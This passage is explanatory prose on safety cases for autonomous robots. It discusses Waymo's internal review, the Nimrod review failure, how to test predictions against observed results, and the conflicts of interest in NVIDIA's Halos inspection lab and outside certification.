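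Haddon-Cave wants insiders to write the safety case because outside consultants may never have seen the equipment, but insiders may be too attached to it to judge it impartially. Waymo tries to get both knowledge and independence. A separate team of safety experts writes its safety case, the people who run each method check that the team has described it correctly, and a third internal reviewer looks for bias. All of them work for Waymo, so this arrangement does not remove the company's interest in a release.

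Reviewers also have to check the safety case. QinetiQ was formally independent of BAE Systems, but its signature added nothing because it had not read the reports. A manufacturer can make a sign-off like this less likely by asking reviewers to list the evidence they examined, the calculations they repeated and the objections they raised.

Comparing predictions with results is a check that depends less on anyone's judgement. During a phased release, Waymo monitors whether its cars perform as the approval assumed. The warehouse team could write down its predictions for encounters per hour, needless stops, stopping distances and the share of workers neither scanner can detect, then compare them with what happens.

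Collisions are too rare to be a good test of the prediction. Even if a prediction of two a year were right, the fleet would have four or more in 14% of years by chance, so four would not show that the prediction was wrong. The share of undetectable workers is much quicker to check. Suppose the ceiling cameras film five of them in the first 10,000 encounters, when the team predicted one. If the prediction were right, the chance of seeing five or more would be 0.4%. Ten robots would have 10,000 encounters in 100 hours each, so the team could find the mistake and slow the fleet before the detector missed anyone.

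### Inspection and certification

A manufacturer can also pay an outside body to assess the robot. An inspection body examines a design or installation and reports whether it meets stated requirements. A certification body formally states that the finished product conforms to a standard, and may rely on inspection reports in deciding this.

NVIDIA runs an inspection body, the Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab, which is accredited under ISO/IEC 17020, the international standard for such bodies. At a robot maker's request, the lab checks whether the maker has integrated NVIDIA's safety platform correctly and met the requirements for AI safety and cybersecurity, then issues a certificate and a report. The maker takes these to an outside company, such as TÜV Rheinland or UL Solutions, which decides whether to certify the complete product. More than 43 companies belong to the programme, including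 Boston Dynamics, and Agility is using it for Digit's safety software and AI.

The case for reusing assessed parts is strong. NVIDIA's computer module has more than 22,000 mechanisms for detecting faults, and a small robot maker could not realistically assess them all. If every maker tried, they would repeat the same work, perhaps less well than a specialist. Reuse also lets the supplier correct a fault for all customers when one of them finds it.

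An assessed part is safe only under the conditions that the assessment assumed. On the Nimrod, engineers fitted the hot duct and the refuelling system 20 years apart, and the danger came from the combination. Inspecting how parts are integrated is therefore useful. If the warehouse robot used NVIDIA's module, somebody would still have to check that the module stays cool enough, that a fault signal reaches the brakes in time and that a cut cable stops the robot. The manufacturer's own person detector would need separate evidence.

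NVIDIA knows its platform better than anyone, but it also profits when robots built on that platform reach the market. Its inspectors have little incentive to conclude that a customer should use a different chip, and they may share the designers' blind spots. A mistake they miss in the platform could affect many makers' robots at once. NVIDIA also has leading roles in the groups responsible for IEC 61508 and ISO/IEC TS 22440, so it helps write the rules that its lab applies.

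Accreditation gives some assurance that the lab is competent and follows proper procedures. The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020 classifies inspection bodies by their independence from the makers of what they inspect, so a buyer can ask which type the lab is.

The outside certifier is the main safeguard, and its value depends on how much it checks for itself. NVIDIA's process saves time because the certifier does not have to assess the platform from scratch. TÜV Rheinland and TÜV SÜD have already assessed parts of that platform, so either could end up relying on its own earlier work. Before accepting a certificate, a warehouse owner should ask which results the certifier reproduced, which it accepted from NVIDIA's lab, and whether anyone outside the manufacturer tested how often the detector misses people.
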